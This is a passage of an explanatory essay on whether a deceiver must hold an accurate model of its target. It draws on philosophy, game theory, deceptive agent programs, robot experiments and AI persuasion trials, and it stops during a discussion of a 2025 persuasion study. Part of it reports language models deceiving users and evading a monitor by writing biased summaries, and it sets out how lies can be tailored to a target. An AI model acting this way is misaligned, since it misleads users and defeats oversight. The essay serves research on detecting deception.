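# Does Deceiving Someone Require an Accurate Internal Model of Them?

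## What counts as deceiving someone, and what counts as having a model of them?

According to a common argument, deceiving a person requires predicting what they believe and how a message will change it, so a capable deceiver must contain an accurate model of its target. For example, a teenager who tells his parents he is spending the evening at the library relies on knowing that they know he has an exam on Friday, don't know that the library shuts at six, and won't ring to check. If they do know the closing time, or do ring, the story probably fails.

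People who work on AI safety care about the argument because it seems to imply that a chatbot that misleads its user must hold an accurate picture of that user somewhere inside it, which someone might be able to find and read. Whether this follows depends largely on what "deceive" and "model" mean, and different writers use these words in different senses.

### Deception with and without intent

The dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives several counterexamples. On the dictionary definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. So does a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore hold that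 deception is always intentional. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb, meaning that the other person must actually come to hold the false belief. If a son tells his parents a false story about going to the library and they see through it, he has lied to them but has not deceived them.

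In intentional deception, the deceiver acts in order to make the target believe something false. AI researchers mostly prefer not to start from intention, because nobody has settled whether a program intends anything. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Under their definition, the system need not have the goal of producing false beliefs, as long as those beliefs arise regularly and serve an outcome that its training or functioning promotes. A poker program's bluff qualifies, and so does sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

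*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) explains this caution by noting that researchers have not yet settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey that shares its main title with the work of Park and colleagues, also leaves out intentions. It looks at whether a signal leads the receiver to form a false belief and act on it, to the sender's benefit.

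Functional deception is the usual name for behaviour that systematically causes false beliefs or mistaken reactions to the deceiver's benefit, whether or not it is intended. The idea comes from the study of animals, and the cognitive scientist Greg Bryant explains the biologists' version in Discover's *Are Humans the Only Animals That Lie?*. In *Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, Krstić (2023) argues that it applies to people too. On his account, a person deceives when the function of their behaviour is to mislead, even if they neither intend nor notice this. He grants that human deceivers usually do intend to mislead.

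### How the definition settles part of the question

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once let out. The owner forms a false belief and the dog benefits from it. If the dog does this regularly, it deceives its owner in the functional sense, though what goes on in its head is an open question.

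On the traditional definition, the dog deceives only if it whines *so that* the owner will believe it needs the toilet. A dog that does this must have some conception of its owner as having beliefs. Courtland (2015) makes this point in *Detecting Animal Deception* about what he calls higher-order deception, which requires second-order intentionality, roughly the capacity for mental states about mental states. So defining deception by the intention to produce a false belief already settles much of the question of whether deceivers model their targets.

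Accuracy is still open, though. The teenager may be quite wrong about why his parents trust him and get his evening out anyway.

It is also possible to require intent and say almost nothing about what is inside the deceiver. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, do this with a formal definition. An agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if

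1. *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false;
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Under the third condition, a tennis umpire who calls a ball in by honest mistake does not deceive anyone. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, meaning that it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place.

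Their main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and the target cannot see which. The signaller retreats or defends, and the target then attacks or holds off. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (retreating if weak, defending if strong). In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but would score only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The target always sees a defence, and its best response is to hold off, which is right nine times in ten.

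All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak. The target acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and would attack if it learned the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent that attack, since it would retreat if the target never attacked. Because it defends whether it is weak or strong, it does not count as believing itself strong.

Yet the deceiver's whole rule of conduct is "defend", which does not refer to the target. The target figures only in the reason for choosing that rule, and the definition doesn't specify whether the signaller stores that reason anywhere. Ward and colleagues leave this open deliberately, to avoid the contentious step of ascribing a theory of mind to AI systems. They also concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. The claim that deceivers must model their targets is close to a truism for the traditional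 kind of deception, but it could be false for deception that is functional, or intentional only in this behavioural sense.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use those attributions to predict or plan. Psychologists usually test for it with a false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the basket" has kept Sally's belief apart from the facts. The belief has to be false for the test to work, because if nobody had moved the marble, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it is.

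Wimmer and Perner ran the original version in 1983. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reprints their abstract. The children heard two stories in which someone moved a character's object while the character was away. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

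In the next part of the experiment, the character wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Because he wrongly believed the object was still where he had left it, he would send the rival to the other place, where it really was, and the friend to the empty one. Children who had understood his false belief also got this right 85% of the time. This is decent evidence that a child who can represent a belief can also follow a plan based on it. However, the children only had to understand a deceiver in a story and did not have to deceive anyone themselves.

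### Knowing the truth and knowing the target

The character in that story may understand his rival perfectly well, but his plan fails because he is wrong about the object. A deceiver can know the truth it is hiding without knowing what the target believes, and vice versa.

Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how much deceiving someone differs from having a model of them. In the first, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is actually dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception, although Michael had no truth in mind to hide. In the second, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim distrusts him and, as Pavel intended, concludes that he must be going to Minsk. This deception works entirely through what Pavel knows about Trofim.

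The argument about target models concerns only this knowledge of the target. This is easy to miss because much of the work on catching deceptive AI concerns the truth instead. Park and colleagues mention several attempts to build "AI lie detectors" that examine a language model's internals and predict whether it represents a sentence as true or false, regardless of its output. Such a detector would find nothing wrong if it were applied to Pavel.

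### Explicit, implicit and absent models

A target model is whatever in a deceiver carries information about what the target believes and how they will react. This is broader than theory of mind. For example, a card player's notebook of how often each opponent folds is a target model, even though it contains nothing about what the opponents believe.

An *explicit* model is a part of the system that one can run or read by itself to predict the target. The bluffing poker player in Smith and colleagues clearly has one. She has a belief about how her opponent will react to the bluff, and she would play differently if that belief were different. She can also say what she expects him to do if she raises, before she makes the bet.

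If a system's model of a target is *implicit*, an observer can recover information about the target from the system's behaviour, but no separate part of the system stores that information. Suppose a dog whines only at the one family member who always gives in. After a week of whining, a visitor could work out which person gives in, though the dog may have nothing more than a learned habit of whining near that person.

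A deceiver with no model of its target carries no information about the target. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. Loaded coins could make this happen as often as one likes, so that the user is wrong about the trading nearly every time, but no one could learn anything about the user from a record of the flips, however long. Whoever loaded the coins may still have known the user well. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about a person who reads a misleading script aloud on cue, since the strategy came from the script and not from the reader.

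Telling an explicit model from an implicit one is harder than defining them. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the whining is probably a conditioned response. If it stops, that is weaker evidence of an explicit model, since the dog may only have learned a second habit of stopping when it sees a frown.

The same problem arises with machines. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this using some representation of what the monitor would detect, or it could have learned a reflex of writing harshly about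 some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, given how narrow the task was, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

### Looking inside a network

For AI systems, that investigation usually means looking inside a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activity. Shkolnikov explains that in a standard language model, the text so far determines the internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate step then picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the scores.

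A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to turn observations into actions. "Always defend" is a policy, and so is the much larger rule that a trained network implements. A system can have a policy without having an explicit model, since the rule may go straight from observation to action.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. For example, they might run the network on a thousand stories. In half of them Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and in the other half she thinks it is in the box. The researchers record the network's activity on each story and train the classifier to tell the two halves apart. If it also succeeds on stories it has not seen, the activity contains information that distinguishes the two cases. Researchers can't tell from the probe alone whether the network uses that information.

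The hope behind the argument is that a deceiver's inner model would be *honest*, meaning that the system keeps it accurate for its own use and does not shape it for an audience. A shopkeeper who cheats on his taxes may keep two ledgers. He writes whatever suits him in the one for the inspector, but he has to keep the other accurate because he uses it to order stock. An honest model can still contain mistakes, as long as nobody put them there for an audience.

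Asking a system to describe its model of someone can't replace examining that model directly. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a language model agrees to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". If it always takes its highest-scoring token up to that point, every run of the game reaches an identical internal state. If it then samples its final answer at random when the user asks for the number, one run may give 7 and another 3. Since the runs were identical until then, none can have been holding its own number, and the language model must have picked the number only when asked. A chatbot could produce its account of what it thinks its user believes in the same way. Even if it does have a model of the user, its account is a message to an audience, like the ledger for the inspector.

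## Why would a deceiver need to predict what the target believes?

The argument that a capable deceiver must contain an accurate model of its target has five steps:

1. A message misleads a person only by way of what that person already believes.
2. Choosing a misleading message means comparing the reactions that different messages would cause.
3. Nobody can compare reactions that haven't happened yet without predicting them.
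4. Wrong predictions cost the deceiver something, so experience or training pushes its predictions towards accuracy.
5. Therefore an accurate model of the target exists inside the deceiver.

It follows more or less from what it is to mislead somebody with a message that success depends on what the target already believes. The teenager's library story, for example, works only on parents who don't know when the library shuts. The relevant beliefs include beliefs about the speaker, which is why Trofim hears "Pinsk" and concludes "Minsk". The target's wishes may matter too. Berke, Sterling and colleagues, in *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires*, note that earlier research found that people fit their lies to what an audience believes, and ask whether they also fit them to what it wants. But all of this concerns the listener, and a misleading script works through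 the listener's beliefs even when the person reading it aloud knows nothing about those beliefs.

A deceiver who knows only one trick and always uses it does not compare how the target might react. According to *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), a more flexible deceiver needs to know which actions create or reinforce a false belief and which keep its real intentions hidden, and it can learn this by putting itself in the target's place.

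The need for prediction is also practical, because a deceiver can often rely on memory instead. A salesman who has tried ten opening lines on a thousand customers can use the one that sold the most. His sales record is a target model in the broad sense, like the card player's notebook, but it contains nothing about what customers believe. Predicting beliefs becomes useful when the deceiver has no record of what worked. The teenager has never used the library story, but he can work out that it will probably succeed from what his parents know and don't know. He could assess other stories he has never told in the same way.

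Whether failure corrects a deceiver's mistakes about the target is an empirical question about learning or, for an AI system, about training. Failure can correct them only if it affects the deceiver or whatever process shapes it. Even then, it puts pressure only on mistakes that lead to a worse choice of message. If the teenager is wrong about why his parents trust him, but would tell the same story if he were right, nothing corrects him.

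So the earlier steps don't establish the conclusion. Pressure towards accuracy may not produce much accuracy, and the predicting may have happened outside the deceiver, as it did for the script reader. To show that the deceiver has an internal model, the argument has to rule out the other ways of being good at deception.

### Three ways to bluff at poker

The most detailed informal attempt to do this comes from an AI safety forum and uses a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has the better hand, and Bob can tell. But his betting and body language convince her that his hand is far better, so she folds.

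A good bluffer in one sense reverses his target's reasoning. Bob starts with the conclusion he wants Alice to reach and works back to the signals that will lead her to it. He could do this with a long enough table of signals and their results. The stronger claim in the forum argument is that Bob has an explicit model that approximates Alice's reactions passably well.

Bob could instead use a simple heuristic, such as acting confident when his cards are bad. Or he could plant a false tell, rubbing his elbows whenever he has a bad hand until Alice relies on it, then rubbing them when he has a very good one. But Alice can learn the rule. Suppose she starts with odds of 99 to 1 that Bob's confidence is genuine. If it is genuine, he has a bad hand one time in ten when he looks confident, and if it is an act, nine times in ten. Each time Bob looks confident and turns over a bad hand, the odds that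 he is acting rise ninefold. After three such hands they are 729 to 99, or about 7 to 1, so from then on she has reason to stay in when he looks confident.

Bob could also rely on a complicated heuristic, a feel for when to bluff that draws on dozens of small cues and that he couldn't put into words. Alice may never work out what he is doing, but she can see that she is losing, and she can change how she makes decisions or look for information that doesn't come from him. Bob developed his feel from the way she used to play, and according to the forum argument he can do little to rebuild it except play many more hands.

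Bob can use a model of Alice to predict how her beliefs will change. Whenever she sees something new, he gives the model the same information. If three exposed bluffs would make her distrust his confidence, he can foresee this and start acting confident when his cards are good, so that she stays in and loses. The model will make mistakes, but Bob can correct it by comparing its predictions with what Alice does.

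The forum author concludes that only the model is stable, meaning that under either alternative Bob would temporarily lose his ability to deceive Alice. This conjecture rests on intuition about cases like this one, not on experiment or proof. It also requires only a modest model, one that approximates how Alice reacts to what she sees at the table and makes better-than-chance predictions about her after she changes.

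The author also allows for mixtures, in which Bob uses a model to invent or check his heuristics. This poses no problem if the question is whether Bob needs a model at some point. It matters more to someone who wants to find the model by examining Bob during the game, since Bob could do his modelling beforehand and use only the resulting rules while playing.

### What the poker argument depends on

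The argument assumes that Alice and Bob play repeatedly, that Alice learns, and that she gets information Bob doesn't control, such as who won the hand and what cards he was holding.

If they play only one hand, Bob has no reason to prefer a model of Alice to heuristics that work on most people. She has never seen his confidence exposed, so her odds are still 99 to 1 in his favour, and acting confident may work as well as a perfect simulation of her would. His bluff still works through her beliefs, and he may still choose it by predicting her reaction.

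Repetition also has to involve the same target. A telephone fraudster who calls ten thousand people once each gets plenty of practice, but he can keep using the same script until warnings about it spread, because each target hears it only once. A chatbot that misled each of its users once, in separate conversations, would be in much the same position.

Poker is also a less favourable example than it seems, because a player who wins when everyone else folds doesn't normally have to show his cards. If Bob's bluff makes Alice fold, she doesn't see the hand that would have exposed it. She can still notice that she is losing, and she can pay to see his cards now and then. Outside poker, the target may have no equivalent of either. Parents who never ring the library or hear about its opening hours can believe the same story every Friday.

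A further condition is that Bob can update his model only on information that he *knows* Alice has. If a friend tells her in private about the elbow-rubbing, Bob's model will still predict that she'll be fooled, but she won't be. The information has to be something Bob can see but doesn't control, such as cards turned over on a table. A conversation between the teenager's parents and a neighbour doesn't qualify.

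### Can a complicated heuristic keep up?

The weakest step is the claim that Bob can't relearn a complicated heuristic as fast as Alice changes. When she changes, both the heuristic and his model of her go out of date. Bob updates both by watching her play, but the two take different amounts of time to update.

Suppose Alice overhauls her play every 200 hands. If Bob needs 20 hands to adjust, he is effective 90% of the time. A model of her that lets him adjust in 5 hands raises that to 97.5%, which may not be worth the effort of building and running it. But if she changes every 25 hands, he is effective 20% of the time without the model and 80% with it. So "stable" is a matter of degree here, and it depends on how often Alice changes and how quickly Bob adjusts, which the forum argument doesn't measure.

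Alice also has reasons to change slowly. She knows she is losing but not which of her habits Bob is exploiting, so she mostly has to guess what to change. If she was a decent player to begin with, many of the possible changes will make her play worse.

Bob may not need to relearn his heuristic, because it can take Alice's recent behaviour as an input. For example, the rule "Bluff less after she has called twice" adjusts to a more suspicious Alice without simulating her. With enough such rules, Bob could handle most of the changes she is likely to make. A set of rules this sensitive to Alice probably amounts to an implicit model of her, but it needn't contain an explicit one, and the forum argument was meant to show that Bob needs an explicit model.

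Alice could also change her play in ways that make Bob's model much less useful. The forum author points out that she could make it chaotic, so that tiny differences in circumstances lead to very different decisions. Bob's model would then have to be extremely good to be of any use. The model has its clearest advantage when Alice changes too quickly for Bob's habits to catch up, but in a regular enough pattern and in response to events he can see. That may describe a lot of real deception between people who know each other well, but it doesn't cover everything a capable deceiver might do. In game theory, for example, there are bluffing rules that a target can know in full and still not exploit.

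### Programs built to model their targets

Well before modern chatbots, some AI researchers assumed that a deceiving program would reason about the mind of whoever it was talking to. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi expected such programs to be useful. His *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* gives the examples of a database that protects confidential records by giving an unauthorised user a cover story and a bidding agent that conceals how much its owner would pay.

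*Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) describes agents that can deceive each other in a world of toy blocks. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) explains that these agents want to build different structures from the same blocks, and can act alone or ask others for help. Each agent plans using what it knows about the others, and may lie about its abilities, goals or personality when their goals conflict. But it can't lie about requests it has made or plans to make, because it would have to reason about the other agents' reasoning, which GOLEM can't represent.

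Dias and colleagues built agents with this extra layer for a version of the party game Werewolf. One player is secretly the werewolf and tries to survive while the players accuse one another. An agent with a one-level theory of mind represents what another player believes. With two levels, it also represents what that player thinks the others believe, so a werewolf can check whether a villager thinks someone else suspects the werewolf. In a group of three, a two-level agent needs six models, and a four-level agent needs thirty. The program updates each player's model only with events that player could have perceived, so after a whisper it updates only the model of the person who heard it. Dias and colleagues report results consistent with their hypothesis that two levels support deception better than one.

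*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) describes a simulator called Mouth of Truth, in which a sender plans a message by estimating how it will affect the receiver's mind. The sender takes into account how plausible the content is and how well informed the source seems. It stores beliefs as a network linked by probabilities, so it can weaken one belief by targeting another. To make the receiver doubt that it rained, for example, it can claim that the ground outside is dry. But as Dias and colleagues point out, the sender acts as if the receiver had the same beliefs and rules of reasoning as itself, so its model of the receiver is accurate only as far as the two are alike. The Werewolf agents similarly assume that everyone else draws inferences by the same rules as they do.

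Other researchers model the target differently. Micah Clark's "lying machine" (2010) constructs misleading arguments from known fallacies in human reasoning, so it relies on errors that people make in general. Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* (2011) describes an algorithm that chooses a robot's deceptive action using a model of the individual it is trying to deceive. Bridewell and Isaac's *Recognizing Deception* (2011) starts with the problem of detecting deception and models how one agent attributes beliefs to another. Isaac and Bridewell's *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017) argues that machines need a theory of mind both to deceive and to detect deception. Its framework includes the speaker's ulterior motive, but it describes abstract agents and not a working program.

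*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that follows this argument almost step by step. Donald, a car dealer, wants to sell a BMW he believes is unsafe. Ivan, the buyer, believes he should buy a car if it is safe, but doesn't know whether this one is. Donald's model of Ivan consists of little more than those two facts. When Ivan asks about safety, Donald adds each possible answer to his model of Ivan's beliefs and checks what follows. Saying the car is unsafe would give Ivan no reason to buy it, while saying it is safe would lead him to conclude that he should, so Donald wants to say it is safe.

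Before lying, Donald estimates his chance of success as

*θ = α × β × γ*,

where α is Ivan's trust in him, β is his skill at reading that trust, and γ is his confidence in his model of Ivan. All three are 0.8 in the car example, which gives about 0.51. A "reckless" Donald lies whenever the estimate is at least 0.25, so he says that the car is safe. Ivan is "sceptical" and believes only people he trusts to at least 0.75, but Donald passes, and Ivan decides to buy.

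Donald's model of Ivan is accurate because the researchers wrote the same buying rule into both programs. They also set the values of α, β and γ by hand, and don't explain how a deceiver would work them out. Programs like this show that a model of the target is enough for deception in a very small world, but they can't show that a deceiver needs one, because the programmers supplied the model.

Sarkadi and colleagues argue separately that deception requires a theory of the target's mind, because the deceiver, Donald, can't know what the target, Ivan, will infer unless he knows what Ivan knows and can reason as Ivan does. If Donald lacked such a theory and Ivan still ended up with a false belief, they would not call it deception, since Donald might have acted at random. This is true of deception as they define it, which requires intent, but it leaves out habits that reliably mislead people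 without any reasoning behind them. Their review of earlier work includes a 2018 program, by several of the same researchers, that can lie and deceive without simulating its target. It also mentions a 1987 model of deception in the game of battleships, in which the programmer improves the computer's strategy after a human beats it, so the programmer would do much of the learning about the opponent.

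Later researchers in this tradition were still unsure how much a theory of mind helps deceivers. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* describes simulated societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind, built to study how it affects deception under evolutionary pressure.

Sarkadi and colleagues also found that a false prediction can get the deceiver what he wants. In another run, Ivan's trust is only 0.4, so the estimate falls to about 0.26. Donald is now "cautious" and lies only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so he truthfully says that the car is unsafe. He assumes in his simulation that Ivan will believe whatever he hears, and therefore expects to lose the sale. But the sceptical Ivan takes the answer for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. To bring this about on purpose, Donald would have to represent what Ivan thinks of *him*, and his model of Ivan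 doesn't include that.

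## How accurate must the deceiver's picture of the target be?

Donald, the simulated car dealer, sold an unsafe car even though he predicted Ivan's reaction wrongly. He was lucky, but many mistakes about a target don't hurt the deceiver's chances, because he would have said the same thing if he had understood the target correctly. Other mistakes ruin the attempt. An invented example with a human seller can quantify the difference.

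### One lie for everyone, or a guess about each buyer

A man is selling a car with damage he never repaired. Half of the buyers have inspected the car before they talk to him, and he can't tell which half. He has two lies to choose from. He can say that the car has no damage, or he can admit the damage and say that a garage repaired it. Suppose the lies convince the following shares of buyers:

| | Buyers who haven't inspected | Buyers who have inspected | All buyers |
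|---|---|---|---|
| "No damage" | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| "It was repaired" | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The repair story explains what the second group saw, but it alerts the first group to a problem they didn't know about.

A seller who knows nothing about the individual buyer should tell everyone the repair story, which works 60% of the time. If he always knew whether a buyer had inspected the car, he could choose the better lie each time and succeed with 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%. Perfect knowledge of this one fact therefore adds 25 percentage points, but he can achieve most of that 85% without it.

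Now suppose he guesses whether each buyer has inspected the car, and his guess is right with probability *q* for both kinds of buyer. If he always acts on the guess, his chance of success is

0.5 × [0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)] + 0.5 × [0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)] = 0.25 + 0.6*q*.

This is more than 0.6 only if *q* is above 0.583. If he guesses by tossing a coin, he succeeds 55% of the time and would do better to ignore his guesses. If he is right 70% of the time, he succeeds 67% of the time, seven points above the 60% he would get by ignoring them. This complicates the idea that failure pushes a deceiver towards an accurate model. A seller who starts with poor guesses and acts on them does worse than one who doesn't guess, so he might learn by trial and error to stop guessing before he becomes good at it.

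He could avoid this by acting on a guess only when he is confident enough. Let *p* be the probability, given everything he has noticed, that this buyer hasn't inspected the car. "No damage" then works with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p* and the repair story with probability 0.8 − 0.4*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.583, so he should tell the repair story unless he is at least that sure the buyer hasn't looked. A seller who says 60% when the evidence supports 99% has a poor picture of his buyer, but he tells the same lie and sells just as many cars as a seller who correctly says 99%.

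One mistake also lowers the seller's chance of success more than the other. Saying "no damage" to someone who has seen the damage lowers it from 80% to 10%, while telling the repair story to someone who hasn't looked lowers it from 90% to 40%. Suppose two sellers each guess correctly 70% of the time whether a buyer has inspected the car. One is right about 90% of the buyers who have and 50% of those who haven't, and he succeeds with 69% of buyers overall. The other has these two accuracy rates reversed and succeeds with 65%. So the overall accuracy of a deceiver's model doesn't determine how often he will succeed.

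### When a small mistake costs everything

The losses can be far more lopsided than this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly.

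Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with one that always finds the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

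Suppose the prosecutor is wrong about the judge, and she requires a 0.6 probability of guilt to convict. The same investigation raises her estimate only to 0.5, so she convicts nobody. If he had planned for 0.6, he would have chosen an investigation that incriminates only 20 of the innocent defendants. Then 30 of the 50 incriminated defendants would be guilty, and she would convict all 50.

In general, a plan made for a threshold *s* leads to conviction in a fraction 0.3/*s* of cases if the judge's real threshold is *s* or lower, and in none if it is higher. In this example, the prosecutor loses 10 convictions if he overestimates her threshold by 0.1 and 50 if he underestimates it by 0.1. He gets no convictions even if he plans for 0.59 when she requires 0.6.

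He can protect himself by being cautious. If he thinks 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely, planning for 0.6 guarantees him 50 convictions, while planning for 0.5 gives him an average of 30. He should plan for the more lenient judge only if he is more than five-sixths sure that he faces her. Robertson finds a similar pattern in a model where the judge dislikes a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain from persuasion even if her dislike is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it.

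In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows how often defendants are guilty and the prosecutor doesn't. In the original example, too, overestimating this rate would hurt the prosecutor more than underestimating it. Suppose he plans for 30% guilt and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. If only 25% of defendants are guilty, an incriminating result means a 44% chance of guilt, and she convicts nobody. If 35% are guilty, she convicts 63% of defendants, when a better plan would have got him 70%.

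The prosecutor needs more accurate information than the car seller because he can adjust his message more finely. The seller has only two lies to choose from, so he would pick the same one under a wide range of beliefs about the buyer. The prosecutor can mix true and false incrimination in any proportion, and he gets the most convictions by giving the judge barely enough evidence, which leaves no room for error about how much the judge requires. A deceiver who isn't sure of his target can allow a margin for error and accept a somewhat smaller gain.

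The prosecutor isn't deceiving anyone. Kamenica (2019) explains that the audience in these models understands how the information is produced and responds to it rationally. When the judge convicts at a 50% probability of guilt, half of the people she convicts are guilty, as she expects. The example shows only how sensitive a plan can be to a mistake about its audience. But a forger has a similar problem with a target who needs a certain amount of evidence, since the forgery fails if he provides too little, while providing somewhat too much probably only means extra work.

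### Robots with better and worse models

Wagner and Arkin tested how much a deceiver gains from knowing its target. They argue in *Acting Deceptively* that a robot needs specific knowledge of the individual it is trying to deceive. They use "deception" in the functional sense and add that this knowledge "need not be explicit". Camouflage, for example, depends on what a predator's eyes can detect, although the camouflaged animal may know nothing about eyes.

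In their simulation, one robot hides in one of three corridors and another, the seeker, can search only one. The hider leaves a false clue, which can be a heat source, a sound or a set of tracks. There are eight types of seeker, one for every combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including one with no sensors. A clue misleads only a seeker that can sense it. Before choosing a clue, the hider can ask up to three questions about which sensors the seeker has, and the seeker answers truthfully.

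The hider escaped 78% of the time when it asked no questions and 95% of the time when it asked all three. Wagner and Arkin did 30 runs for each number of questions, and each run probably contained several games, since these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30. Against a seeker without sensors, which can only pick a corridor at random, the hider escaped about 66% of the time. So a clue chosen blindly raised the escape rate about 12 percentage points above chance, and knowing the seeker's sensors added another 17.

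However, the hider needs this knowledge only because it has to choose between clues. If it could leave heat, sound and tracks in the same wrong corridor, and seekers always followed a clue they could sense, it would fool every seeker with at least one sensor. If the eight types of seeker were also equally common, it would escape about 96% of the time without asking anything. The car seller can't combine his two lies this way, because they contradict each other.

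Wagner and Arkin also tried the game with two small wheeled robots. The hider knocked over coloured markers on its way to a hiding place. It learned which markers tended to fall from ten practice drives to each place. To deceive the seeker, it knocked over the markers for one place and then went to another. This worked in 15 of 20 trials, and in all five failures the hider had hit the wrong markers or missed them.

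The seeker had made its own practice drives, and its figures differed from the hider's. The hider estimated that driving to the centre always knocked over the red marker, but the seeker estimated that this happened only half the time. The hider therefore had an inaccurate estimate of what the seeker believed about the markers. This caused none of the failures, because under both sets of figures a fallen red marker on its own pointed to the centre more than to anywhere else.

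A deceiver also does not have to succeed every time. In a separate simulation of 1,000 random situations, Wagner and Arkin made one in five deceptions fail, and the deceiver still scored significantly higher than an agent that never deceived.

A later experiment changes what the robot assumes about its target. In Alan Wagner's *Lies and Deception* (2016), a robot looks at a playing card, a person guesses the card's colour, and the robot announces whether the guess was right. The robot gains if the person thinks the guess was wrong, so it has a reason to lie about correct guesses. The person can challenge the announcement, and the robot loses extra points if the challenge exposes a lie.

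For the experiment, the person always guessed correctly. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged the robot with probability 0.8, and people in green doctors' uniforms with probability 0.2. Each version of the robot played 24 rounds, six with each person.

| What the robot assumed | Lied to likely challengers | Lied to unlikely challengers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone challenges half the time | 100% | 100% | −240 |
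| Each person has their own rate, learned from scratch | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| The same, but people in the same uniform behave alike | 25% | 92% | −160 |

Modelling each person separately helped only a little, probably because the robot had just six rounds with each person and used some of them to find out how that person behaved. The stereotype helped more because the robot could apply it from the first round. The experiment is so small, though, that the difference between lying to 50% and 25% of likely challengers comes to three lies.

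Wagner's scores are consistent with the robot gaining 10 points for an unchallenged lie, losing 10 for telling the truth and losing 30 for a lie that the person exposes. With those payoffs, lying is worthwhile if the chance of a challenge is below 50%. A robot that thought the prisoners challenged 60% of the time would therefore behave the same way as one that thought they did so 80% of the time. But the robot that assumed 50% for everyone was exactly on the dividing line, and it always lied. It scored −240, the same as if it had told the truth in every round.

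### Does it help an AI to know whom it is persuading?

Trials of AI persuasion come closest to testing this question on a large scale with human targets. Researchers give a language model information about the person it is talking to and measure whether that makes it more persuasive.

In the largest of these trials, 76,977 British adults talked to language models that argued for a position on a political issue (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. In one, they gave the language model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the other two, they trained a model on data that also included nine facts about participants, such as age, gender and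 party. One of these methods trained the language model itself, and the other trained a second model to choose between possible replies.

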